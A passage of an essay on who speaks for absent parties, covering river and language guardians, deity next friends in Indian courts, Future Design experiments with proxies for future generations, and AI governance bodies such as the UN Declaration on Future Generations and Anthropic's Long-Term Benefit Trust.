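$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n = 1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

where $p$ is each group's chance of suing and $n$ is the number of groups. A single guardian would have to be willing to sue in 88% of such cases to protect the river as reliably. A company that wants to build the dam can concentrate on persuading that guardian, or the minister who pays for the office. It would find 20 groups much harder to win over. In practice their decisions are not independent, since one large donor may fund several of them or one government may frighten them all, so the real advantage is smaller.

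More lawsuits do not always help the river. One group may oppose the dam because it would block migrating fish, while another supports it because hydropower replaces coal and a warmer river would kill the same fish. Open standing brings both arguments to a judge who may know little about fish biology. A badly prepared plaintiff can also lose and set a precedent that hurts later plaintiffs.

Between lawsuits, a fixed guardian can attend planning meetings, keep records for decades and negotiate, which a changing set of plaintiffs cannot easily do. Los Cedros had a capable plaintiff in court but no independent guardian to run the forest's plan afterwards. People also know whom to blame when a fixed guardian fails. But the choice of guardian matters a great deal, and governments tend to choose themselves, as in the Colombian decree.

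Spain's mixture looks better than either arrangement alone, though it makes settlements less secure. A farming company might agree with the Committee of Representatives to cut its fertiliser use by half, and a resident could then sue in the lagoon's name for a complete ban. This risk would give the company less reason to negotiate. But the company would also gain less from capturing the committee, because the committee's approval could not stop a resident from suing.

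## Languages and deities: representatives for a culture

A culture's trustee is easier to correct than the guardian of a river or lagoon. Speakers of a language can object when their trustee is wrong, whereas the Mar Menor lagoon can't object if a resident who sues in its name misjudges what it needs. But a culture's trustee is also harder to choose, because each faction can put forward its own candidate.

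People may not even agree on who belongs to the culture. Suppose the fishing community below the dam has 2,000 members, of whom only 400 still speak its language, and it can afford either a radio station in the language or classes for beginners. The speakers prefer the station by 300 votes to 100, and the other members prefer the classes by 1,200 to 400. A trustee who answers only to the speakers would fund the station, while one who answers to all the members would fund the classes, which win by 1,300 votes to 700 overall. Another vote would not settle this, because the members disagree about who should have a vote.

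The trustee also has to decide what to protect. A language survives if parents speak it to their children, but schools and broadcasters help pass it on, and they also employ people. A school can keep its name, budget and teachers while the pupils talk to each other in the majority language. A trustee who fights for that school may be protecting the institution, or the people who run it, more than the use of the language.

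### Te Mātāwai and the Māori language

In New Zealand's *Māori Language Act 2016*, the Crown acknowledges the harm done by generations of policies that failed to protect the Māori language. Under the Act, iwi and Māori are the language's kaitiaki, or guardians, and a body called Te Mātāwai acts on their behalf. Te Pou Tupua, by contrast, acts in the name of the Whanganui River itself. The Act does not make the language a legal person.

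As passed, the Act gives Te Mātāwai 13 members. Seven regional groups of iwi appoint one each, four come from organisations working in education, media, the community and urban Māori affairs, and the Minister for Māori Development appoints the other two. To choose a regional member, each iwi in the region may send one representative to a selection group, and at least 60% of the iwi must do so. The northern region of Te Tai Tokerau has 16 iwi on its list, so at least ten must take part. If a region leaves a vacancy open for three months, the minister must fill it, which gives the iwi a reason to agree.

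Members serve for three years and can be reappointed twice. The group that appointed a member can remove them "at any time and for any reason" if it considers the matter properly and treats the member fairly. This is close to the accountability that Pitkin wanted, and a river cannot hold its representatives to account in this way. Decisions need a majority of the votes cast, so the seven regional members can always outvote the minister's two appointees if they agree.

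However, members are accountable to organisations, and individual speakers have no direct vote. An iwi has one representative in the selection group, whatever its size. A single organisation, the National Urban Māori Authority, fills the urban seat. Selection groups must consider candidates' proficiency in Māori, but only as one of seven matters, including governance and management. In the fishing community, similar rules would give the 1,600 people who no longer speak the language a large say.

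New Zealand has a good reason for this, because excluding people from decisions about a language they never learned would be unfair if the state helped to stop their families passing it on. The weakness is that some organisations that choose Te Mātāwai's members may also want grants from it. Members must disclose their interests, which helps, but a speaker with no ties to these organisations still depends on them to raise a complaint.

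The Act divides the work between two strategies. The minister issues the Maihi Karauna, the Crown's strategy for promoting the language in New Zealand as a whole, and must first consult Te Mātāwai. An older public body, the Māori Language Commission (Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori), leads its coordination. Te Mātāwai writes the Maihi Māori, the strategy for iwi and Māori, and can approve it without the minister's consent. It also has some influence over the Crown's strategy, because it nominates three of the commission's five members. It appoints four of the seven directors of the Māori Television Service but cannot instruct the broadcaster about news or particular programmes.

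The Crown has more control over the money. Each year Te Mātāwai must agree with the minister on what it will deliver with the funds Parliament provides, and it is accountable to the minister for keeping that agreement. The New Zealand Government's budget restricts this funding to community projects under the Maihi Māori and to the running of Te Mātāwai. A minister who dislikes the strategy cannot veto it but can refuse to pay for parts of it. Te Pou Tupua's funding is more secure because the Crown promised it a fixed sum for 20 years.

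Te Mātāwai's *Pūrongo ā-Tau 2024–2025 Annual Report* (2025) reports investments of NZ$11.4 million for the year. Of its 312 contracts, 219 were for wānanga, or gatherings for learning. According to the report, 96% of investments helped to pass the language from one generation to the next. This is weak evidence because Te Mātāwai was judging its own grants. Karl Smith, the acting chief executive, wrote that the organisation still needed to learn more about how its funding affects whether families acquire and keep the language. Even so, Te Mātāwai measures whether the language is passed on, which is a harder test than counting the organisations it funds.

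The division of work may soon change. In June 2025 an advisory group recommended restructuring the language bodies and uniting the two strategies around one definition of a living language, so that the Crown could get better results from the money it spends on running the bodies. Te Mātāwai's co-chairs welcomed the recommendations, though they also depend on the Crown for money. The *Maihi Karauna Annual Report 2024/25* mentions funding constraints and changes of direction that had created uncertainty. A shared definition could prevent duplicated work. But if the Crown makes the final decision on that definition, Te Mātāwai could keep all its seats and still lose much of its freedom to decide what the language needs.

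### The Welsh Language Commissioner

In Wales, one regulator, the Welsh Language Commissioner, does much of this work and has powers that Te Mātāwai lacks over other organisations. Regulations set standards for how public bodies must use and consider Welsh, and anyone who thinks a body has broken a standard can complain.

Section 77 of the *Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011* allows the Welsh Language Commissioner to order a body that has broken a standard to take particular steps or to prepare a plan to stop it happening again. The commissioner can also publicise the failure or impose a fine. Under the commissioner's *Enforcement policy*, fines are possible only in some serious cases.

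Many orders concern small things. In January 2026 the Welsh Language Commissioner (2026) dealt with a complaint about GoSafe, a road-safety website that North Wales Police was responsible for. The commissioner gave the chief constable one month to add a clear link to the Welsh version on every English page that had one. The order makes it easier to read the site in Welsh.

A larger dispute concerned a council's decision to sell the site of YGG Felindre, a Welsh-medium primary school, instead of keeping it for community use. Local Government Lawyer reported that the commissioner treated the sale as a policy decision, which brought it under the standards. The council had neither consulted the public nor assessed how the sale would affect the Welsh language. A tribunal affirmed that the council must consider the language in all policy decisions about its community property.

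Public bodies and their taxpayers, including those who speak no Welsh, pay for such rulings. A council that wants to sell an empty school must first pay for a consultation and an assessment, and it may lose a buyer while it waits. It can reasonably object that the commissioner pays none of these costs and so has little reason to keep them low. It can also object that an assessment may change nothing, because the council can still sell the building once it has considered the language. The law offers some protection against excessive fines. According to the *Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011), the commissioner must consider how serious the failure was, the circumstances of the body that would pay, and the need to prevent a repeat.

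Campaigners have the opposite complaint. Cymdeithas yr Iaith's *‘Unbelievable’ u-turn over Wrexham council language fine* describes how a proposed verdict against Wrexham council included a fine, which the commissioner's office then dropped. An officer explained that nobody had discussed the fine with the commissioner when presenting the proposed report. In *Councils admit breaching Welsh Language Standards but no formal investigation launched*, Jones (2026) reports a milder case, in which the Vale of Glamorgan and Newport councils answered a man's Welsh-language information requests in English. Both councils admitted the failure, and the commissioner decided not to investigate formally, which the man criticised. A formal investigation might have added little, but a regulator who rarely punishes admitted breaches gives other councils less reason to be careful.

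These campaigners also speak for Welsh, though nobody appointed them. One of their complaints to the commissioner concerned Carmarthenshire council's plan to close Ysgol Llansteffan, a Welsh-medium school. According to Cymdeithas yr Iaith's own account, *Failure to comply in consultation on school's future* (2026), the commissioner agreed that the council had not properly assessed the effect on Welsh before it decided to publish the closure notice, and the council had conceded that its original assessment was insufficient. But the commissioner rejected the group's claim that other Welsh-medium schools in the area had too little room.

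The commissioner therefore did not assume that protecting a Welsh-medium school always protects Welsh. If pupils can move to another Welsh-medium school nearby, the language may survive the closure. A campaign group with members at the school would find this harder to accept. This is an advantage of having an official who can listen to rival spokespersons without being one of them.

The commissioner has authority only over the organisations that the standards cover. Parents who stop speaking Welsh to their children break no standard, although their choice may matter more to the language than any website. Te Mātāwai, by contrast, can pay for a gathering where parents practise Māori with their children, but it cannot order a council to assess a school closure.

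### A family idol in Calcutta

Indian courts have long had to choose between rival spokespersons for a deity. In Hindu law, a consecrated idol can own property and appear in court. A manager called a shebait looks after the deity's worship and property, and normally sues on its behalf. If the shebait cannot be trusted to do this, another person, called a next friend, may be able to sue in the deity's name.

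The Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British India, considered the shebait's position in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925). Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy man in Calcutta, had set up an idol in his house before his death in 1846. (There were three idols, but the judges discussed the main one for simplicity.) His adopted son later built a hall of worship for it. After the son died, his three sons took year-long turns conducting the worship. One of them, Pramatha, moved the idol to his own house during his turn. In 1917 his brother Pradyumna objected because, under a deed their father had signed in 1888, the idol had to stay in the hall unless the family provided another hall of at least the same value.

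One barrister argued that the idol had simply been the father's property. When the judges pressed him, he said the father could have thrown it into the river. The Privy Council rejected this argument and compared the shebait to the manager of a child's estate. It held that the father had given the hall to the idol, and that this gift did not oblige the idol to stay there. If the family was considering a move, "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected", and the idol would express its will through its guardian.

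This creates a problem when the guardian changes every year. The idol would apparently want to move during Pramatha's turn and stay where it was during Pradyumna's. The third brother also opposed the move, so a majority vote would have kept the idol in the hall, but the Privy Council did not decide the case that way. It pointed out that the brothers were arguing about their own rights and that nobody else represented the idol, though the result might seriously affect it.

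The Privy Council therefore sent the case back to India and said that the idol should appear through "a disinterested next friend appointed by the Court". It also wanted the women of the family to join the case. They could not manage the idol but had a right to take part in its worship, and the brothers' dispute could have left them without access to it. A new scheme would then regulate the worship.

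A disinterested spokesperson still needs some idea of what is good for an idol. The judges' standard was the reverent and proper conduct of worship by the family. They approved of an earlier case in which a household that could no longer afford the worship gave its idol to relatives, with the whole family's agreement. The original family shrine ended, but the worship continued. In the judges' view, the shebait's office exists for the sake of the worship, and its holder may not use the idol as he likes.

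Later courts extended this reasoning to shebaits accused of wrongdoing. In one judgment, available on the Indian law database Indian Kanoon, the judge cited the Mullick case and said that nobody could expect a shebait to sue himself. The environment ministry, as a guardian of the Atrato, is in a similar position.

### Two claims to speak for Ram

The Supreme Court of India heard a far more consequential dispute over about 1,500 square yards of land in Ayodhya, where many Hindus believe the god Ram was born. A mosque, the Babri Masjid, stood on the site until a crowd tore it down in December 1992. Hindus and Muslims both claimed the land, and two Hindu parties also disagreed about who could sue on the deity's behalf.

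As the Supreme Court of India's *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs Versus Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019) recounts, the Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order, sued in 1959 for control of what it considered a temple, claiming to be the shebait. In 1989 Devki Nandan Agarwal sued separately as next friend of the deity and of the birthplace. The Akhara replied that only a shebait could sue for the deity, and that Agarwal had not even accused it of mismanagement.

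Rajeev Dhavan, the lawyer for the Muslim side, agreed that the Akhara was the shebait but argued that it had sued too late to recover the site. If the Court had accepted both points, the Akhara would have lost its own case and Agarwal could not have brought his. Dhavan's argument shows that opponents benefit if the law recognises only one spokesperson and that spokesperson can no longer win.

The Court accepted the general rule that a lawful shebait who is able and willing to protect the deity has the exclusive right to sue for it. A judgment in such a case binds the deity, and if any stranger could sue, the deity would be "at the mercy of numerous individuals claiming to be 'next friend'". Ecuador took that risk when it let anyone sue for nature. The Court allowed worshippers to sue when a shebait is negligent or makes a claim hostile to the deity. A worshipper who sues in their own name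 can ask a court to declare that a sale of the deity's land does not bind the deity, but cannot recover the land for it. Someone who sues as the deity's next friend can ask for the land back.

If the fishing community had a similar rule, its council of elders might speak for the language by default, and a dissatisfied speaker could go to court only after showing that the council had neglected the language or acted against it. This would prevent a new lawsuit after every disagreement. But it would also protect a mediocre council, because a critic with a better plan would still have to prove a serious failure.

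The rule also makes it important to know who counts as a shebait. A priest who conducts the worship is the shebait's employee, and he and his family do not acquire the office by doing the work, even for generations. A shebait usually has a right to part of the income from the deity's property, and the Court described the position as a mixture of duty and personal interest. The income gives a shebait a reason to look after the property, but also to hold on to the office when someone else would do the job better.

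The Supreme Court of India held that the Akhara had sued too late and was not the shebait. If the Akhara had been the shebait, the International Business Times explained, the next friend's case would have failed unless the Akhara had acted against the deity's interests. The Court awarded the land to the deity, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Ayodhya Title Dispute*. The Wire reported that the Sunni Waqf Board, the main Muslim party, was to receive five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya.

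Whether the deity's case could go ahead depended on who spoke for the deity, but the judges decided who owned the land by comparing the evidence for the deity's claim with the evidence for the Waqf Board's. Even a next friend with nothing to gain personally would have argued for one community's claim against another's. The Privy Council's idea of a disinterested spokesperson works best inside a family or a religious community that already agrees on what to preserve.

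The ruling gave less to the people who wanted to run the site than an earlier one had. In 2010 the Allahabad High Court had divided the land into three equal parts and given one to the Akhara. The Supreme Court acknowledged the Akhara's historical presence there but gave the land to the deity alone, and told the central government to set up a trust or similar body to take charge of it. Worshippers had not chosen Agarwal, and the ruling let the government, not them, decide how to set up the body that would replace him.

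## Experiments in which a participant stands in for future people

Researchers can test on a small scale whether a proxy for future people changes a decision, by giving some groups a proxy and leaving other groups without one. The M4 relief road allows no such comparison, because nobody can rerun the inquiry without Howe to see whether Drakeford would still have cancelled the road. Much of this experimental work belongs to Future Design, a research programme that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed. Its researchers call such a proxy an "imaginary future generation". Kobayashi writes in *Future Design Research* that one of the programme's goals is to bring people whose job is to represent future generations into political decision-making.

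### Students in Kochi

The main experiment took place at Kochi University of Technology in Japan in 2014, with 210 students. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, put them into groups of three. Each group had ten minutes to choose between option A, worth 3,600 yen, and option B, worth 2,700 yen, and to agree how to share the money. If the group chose A, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group. If it chose B, the next group had the same choice. In general, if $a$ earlier groups had chosen A, a group could take

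$$3600 - 900a \ \text{(option A)} \quad \text{or} \quad 2700 - 900a \ \text{(option B)}$$

A group that chooses option A earns 900 yen more than it would from B, but reduces every later group's earnings by 900 yen. If five groups all choose B, they earn a total of 13,500 yen. If they all choose A, they earn 9,000 yen and the fifth group gets nothing. B is the sustainable choice, but each group earns more from A because later groups cannot reward or punish earlier ones.

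The researchers ran 12 chains of groups, and 180 students in the first five groups of each chain made decisions. The other 30 students formed a sixth group that only received money. In seven chains, one member of each group drew a card that made them the proxy. The researchers told the proxy to negotiate for the people in later groups and required the proxy to announce this role at the start. But the proxy's pay came from the present group's money, so a proxy who argued successfully for option B earned less.

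The sustainable option was chosen by 21 of the 35 groups with a proxy for future people (60%), compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one (28%). The proxies seem to have influenced the other members of their groups, 36 of whom (out of 67) favoured the sustainable option by the end, compared with 21 of the 75 people in groups without a proxy. Discussions lasted almost six minutes on average with a proxy and three and a half without. However, ten of the 33 proxies whose final opinion the researchers could classify went against their instructions and favoured the other option.

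After the decision, each student completed a questionnaire that identified "prosocial" people, who generally care about what others receive. In groups of only prosocial people, the proxy made little difference. Among the remaining groups, 13 of the 21 with a proxy chose the sustainable option, compared with none of the nine without one. This suggests that a proxy helps most where concern for others is weakest, though nine groups is a very small sample.

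The main result is also less certain than the percentages make it look. Later groups saw earlier choices on a whiteboard and inherited their consequences, so the 60 decisions are not independent. Kamijo and colleagues' main test gives a p-value of 0.019, the probability of a difference at least this large if the proxy had no effect. An exact rank test that counts each of the 12 chains of groups once gives about 0.054, which is borderline.

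Kamijo and colleagues acknowledged that the students may have tried to please the professors who gave them instructions. They also noted that participants could see the next groups in the waiting room, which made later people less abstract than usual. Every chain that was reminded about later groups also had a proxy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the proxy's arguments from the effect of hearing that later groups matter.

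### Adults in Dhaka

*Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2023) reports a similar game in Dhaka, Bangladesh, in which the proxy had no detectable effect. The 396 participants came from a wide range of occupations and included residents of slums. In some groups, one member became a "minister of future" and had to represent later groups, again without extra pay. In each condition, with or without a minister, 12 or 13 of 42 groups (about 30%) chose the sustainable option.

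Shahrier and colleagues attribute the difference to the participants' values, because about 60% of the Kochi students were prosocial but only around 20% of the people in Dhaka were. In Kochi, the proxy helped most in less prosocial groups, which seems to contradict this explanation. However, every Kochi group with a proxy had at least one prosocial member, whereas about half of the Dhaka groups had none. In those Dhaka groups, no more than 12% chose the sustainable option, whether or not they had a minister. Perhaps a proxy needs at least one sympathetic listener, but neither experiment set out to test this. Alternatively, adults in Dhaka may simply have felt less pressure to please a professor.

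A different method worked much better in Dhaka. All three members of a group first imagined they were the next group and discussed what they would ask the present group to do. They then returned to their real position and decided. If the request and the decision differed, they settled it by anonymous majority vote. With this method, 39 of 48 groups (81%) chose the sustainable option. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) also found a benefit in a one-person version of the game.

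The 81% is not directly comparable with the minister's 30%, because Shahrier and colleagues ran these sessions in mid-2016, more than a year after the others, and the new method also added a second discussion and sometimes a vote. People who have just asked for option B may also feel awkward about choosing A a few minutes later. Even so, a gap this large is a reason to consider having every decision-maker take future people's side for a while, rather than leaving this to one appointee whom the rest can ignore.

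### Protecting later groups by voting

Later groups can also do well without a representative. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) gave groups of five people a shared pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each group, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

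When people decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of ten units. Even so, only four of the 18 pools in games that continued to a second group survived the first group, and none was full by the fourth. The researchers then let each group vote on how much everyone would take, and applied the middle of the five votes (the median) to all members. All 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted.

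The arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each person independently wants ten units with probability 0.68 and otherwise wants 20. Without a vote, a single greedy member pushes the total to at least 60, so all five must be moderate:

$$0.68^5 \approx 0.15$$

Under the median rule, three moderate members are enough, and the chance of having at least three is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.68^k\, 0.32^{5-k} \approx 0.81$$

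In the experiment, the share of moderate people also rose to 88% under voting, which raises this chance to about 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to hold back because they knew nobody else in their group could take more.

Many more pools collapsed when the vote did not bind everyone. In that version, three members followed the median of their own votes while the other two took as much as they liked. In simulations based on the participants' choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations under full voting, but only 1.5% did under partial voting. A preprint, *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, reports a field experiment that compared one decision-maker per generation with three, and concludes that people alive at the same time can cause damage by failing to coordinate, even if they care about the future.

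Voting and proxies solve different problems. In Hauser's game, most people were willing to leave enough for later groups, and the vote stopped a minority from ruining their efforts. In Kochi, each group made one joint decision, so no member could take more individually, but most people preferred the selfish option. In 18 of the 25 groups without a proxy, no member favoured option B at the end, and a binding vote would have produced option A every time. The valley in the dam example looks more like Kochi. Nine in ten households gain from the dam, so a binding vote would probably approve it, and a proxy for later residents would have to change people's minds.

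The present generation could also bind its successors. *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability* (Halali and Perez, 2025) found that many participants supported such a commitment, even though it had costs. This would reassure people who fear that the next generation will waste what they save. But it also takes a choice away from the people it is meant to help, and their proxy might reasonably object.

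### The town of Yahaba

In 2015, residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, worked on a real plan up to 2060, with some taking the role of imaginary future generations and others speaking for the present. Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations*, call it the first attempt at this kind of participatory negotiation. According to *Significance of emerging practices adopting “Imaginary Future Generations” (Ministry of the Future)*, published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the future groups tended to propose new measures instead of extending existing ones. The present groups agreed with these proposals, and more than half of them entered the final proposal.

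A second exercise, in 2017, resembled the more successful method from Dhaka. Hara (2019) describes how the organisers drew 1,000 residents at random from the town's register and accepted the first 26 who volunteered. These residents formed four groups, two for public housing and two for other public facilities. They met three times between January and March:

- In January they proposed a policy as present residents.
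- In February they repeated the task as imaginary future residents.
- In March, if the two proposals differed, they reflected on both, made a final one and wrote down their reasons for the next generation.

Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of experiencing the role of imaginary future generations in decision-making*, found that residents' perspectives shifted clearly when they took the future role. Many came to hold present and future viewpoints together. But every group played the roles in the same order, and no group met three times without changing roles, so some of the shift may have come from having more time to think. Only 26 of the 1,000 people invited took part, and those who reply first to such an invitation probably care more about the town's future than their neighbours do.

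The town hall evidently found the exercises useful. Osaka University reports that the town hall applied the method to its main administrative plan in 2019. It also set up a Future Strategy Office that year, and the office became a division in 2023. The method is now part of ordinary administration, though the office's existence does not show that the resulting plans are better for people in 2060.

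### Feeling for future people and acting for them

The shift in perspective at Yahaba would matter less if it did not affect decisions, and a recent preregistered experiment gives some reason to worry that it may not. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed future person, or an AI-written letter written as if by their own future child. Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity.

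This experiment differed from the one in Kochi because the letter's readers could not get answers to their objections and did not have to reach an agreement with anybody. Its result is still a good reason not to treat a change in feelings as a change in behaviour. The same caution applies to Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), who tested whether appeals to responsibility, including a role-play as a leader, can widen moral concern for distant future people in a sample of 8,775.

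It also matters which future people a proxy has in mind. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two preregistered studies that used a version of the Kochi game without a proxy. People chose more sustainably when they believed the benefits would go to future members of their own group, and more selfishly when outsiders would benefit. This happened with groups the researchers had created for the study (1,393 people) and with nationality, in a comparison of Japan and China (1,781 people). A proxy asked only to speak for "the future" may therefore picture the descendants of people like themselves. For a river that crosses a border, the proxy's mandate would need to name the people downstream.

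### Persuading a group and knowing what later people need

The Kochi and Dhaka experiments have a more basic limit, which larger samples would not remove. The experimenter defined what was good for later groups as more money. In Kochi every participant saw a diagram of all the payoffs, so the proxy knew exactly which option to support. The experiments tested whether a proxy could persuade a group to choose that option, not whether a proxy could work out what absent people need.

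Outside the laboratory, the second task may be the harder one. A proxy for the valley's residents in 2150 might persuade everyone to keep the river free, when those residents would have preferred cheap electricity. Suppose that the proxy identifies the better option with probability $q$, and raises the chance that the group chooses the option it supports by 32 percentage points, as in Kochi. If a correct choice helps future people by an amount $G$ and a mistaken one hurts them by the same amount, the expected benefit of having a proxy is

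$$0.32 \times \big(qG - (1-q)G\big) = 0.32\,(2q-1)\,G$$

In the Kochi game the proxy was always right ($q = 1$), so the benefit was $0.32G$. A proxy who is right 70% of the time produces a benefit of $0.128G$, and one who guesses at random produces none. If a proxy is wrong more often than right, being more persuasive makes future people worse off. This applies to any proxy, human or AI.

Researchers could measure $q$, at least roughly, by asking participants acting as future residents to rank ten projects for a town, then asking the actual residents to rank the same projects 20 years later. Stone's point that present decisions shape later tastes complicates this comparison, because people who grew up beside a park may like it partly for that reason. Surveying similar towns that made different choices could help reduce this problem. Researchers could not check a river's proxy this way, because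 a river cannot answer questions.

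## Proxy voices in AI governance

People have proposed proxies for decisions about AI even though proxies are hard to check. When Walker called for a pause on Welsh data centres, he used an existing office to comment on one effect of AI. Proposals that go further would put human trustees in the bodies that govern AI, or use an AI system as the spokesperson. A company can also write the interests of absent parties into the goals it trains its AI to pursue.

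### The UN Declaration and the missing envoy

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) at a summit in New York that September, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The declaration defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist", which leaves out today's children. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, describes it as the first intergovernmental agreement to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born.

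António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a Special Envoy for Future Generations to argue for long-term thinking across the UN. Member states only "took note" of his proposal, without committing to it. According to United Nations University, similar ideas go back to the Brundtland Commission of 1987, and many observers thought this one had failed during the negotiations. But in October 2024, the senior UN official Guy Ryder told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres would appoint the envoy in the coming weeks.

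Two years later, the UN still has no envoy. UN staff have written the terms of reference and a budget, but in June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post. Withholding the money stopped the appointment without the kind of law the Knesset had to pass to abolish its commissioner. The official progress tracker, United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and the UN's finances. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, according to Massoud's *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit* (2026), and his successor may not want an envoy.

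Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, thinks that less visible work may matter as much. The UN has planned a network of staff across its bodies who are responsible for future generations, and UN members will review the Declaration in 2028. She contrasts the UN with the European Commission, which adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness in March 2026 and has a named commissioner in charge of it. The strategy strengthens a check on how major proposals affect young people, but even if the check works as intended, it could overlook people living in 2150.

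The Pact for the Future has another annex, the Global Digital Compact, which covers AI. Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo (2025), in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a brief for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, complain that nobody has tried to connect the two annexes. They propose two ways to do so:

- A Global AI Foresight Network would bring governments, businesses and researchers together to compare possible futures and spot risks early. It would complement the scientific panel on AI that the Compact proposed.
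- An Earth Stewardship Initiative would give new work to the UN's Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to self-government. It would review how the world governs shared goods, including AI, and show the long-term consequences of acting or failing to act.

Both bodies could give regulators useful information about what might happen to people in 2100. However, neither would have a member whose job is to object on those people's behalf, and neither could delay a decision. The brief's plan relies on help from the UN envoy for future generations, but there is no such envoy. The brief also lists Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner among current national models, although Hungary abolished the office 13 years earlier. These errors matter because the plan depends on coordinating such institutions.

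### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Trustees already have legal powers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

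In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can replace any who give up too much profit. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to weaken this pressure. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms. According to Anthropic's announcement of one appointment, the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. This keeps investors from choosing the trustees, but it also excludes the public.

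The trust holds a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. The number of these directors was originally planned to increase gradually, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). By early October 2026 the trust could elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous writer, loops. But one of the four seats was empty, so the trust's directors would not have a majority until it filled the seat. If its three directors had disagreed with the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the casting vote.

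Under the structure in the October filing, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders gets a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder who stays at Anthropic has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

The trust's majority may be weaker than it looks. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a second-hand account of the filings, the trust elects three directors and other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Reuters reported in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) that Anthropic was putting Daniela Amodei,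 its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee. If both accounts are right, the founders may be able to influence who holds the deciding seat.

Critics of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have worried from the start about who can change it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In early October 2026 the trust agreement was still not public, so outsiders could not check the details. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left.

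Suppose Anthropic wants to release a model that would earn billions of dollars this decade but might seriously harm people in 2100. The trustees could advise against it. If the company went ahead anyway, the trustees could replace their directors with people who would vote to delay the release. They could not dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but a new board majority might. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees could then try to overrule the trust. The dispute would be between people who work for the company and people its trustees chose.

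The people of 2100 would also get little help from the courts. Under the original design, the company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, but the general public cannot. In Ecuador, by contrast, anyone may sue on behalf of nature. Letting stockholders enforce the agreement creates a conflict of interest, because the trust is supposed to protect humanity from investors.

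The trust is still stronger than most of the offices in Wales, Hungary and the UN in one respect, because it can change who makes the decision instead of having to persuade a minister. But its mandate, "the long-term benefit of humanity", is broad enough to justify either releasing a powerful model early because it might cure diseases or holding it back because it might be dangerous. Anthropic's description of the trustees' expertise does not mention ecosystems or minority cultures. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

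The position of Anthropic's trust will probably get harder. In mid-November, Anthropic was about to become the most valuable public benefit corporation. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by Head Topics, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. The trust's ability to elect directors does not show that it will pass this test.

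### AI as the spokesperson

*Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) proposes using AI systems to speak for future people and nature. The paper calls the output of such a system "AI Voice". An organisation can give the system a right to speak, a right to decide, both or neither, which produces four roles.

| Role | Can it speak? | Can it decide? | Scheuermann and Aristidou's example |
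|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Sets aside time on an agenda for the concerns of silent parties |
| Consultant | Yes | No | Models how urban growth would affect ecosystems and recommends ways to limit the damage |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Divides a conservation budget between projects |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Speaks for wildlife on a conservation board and votes |

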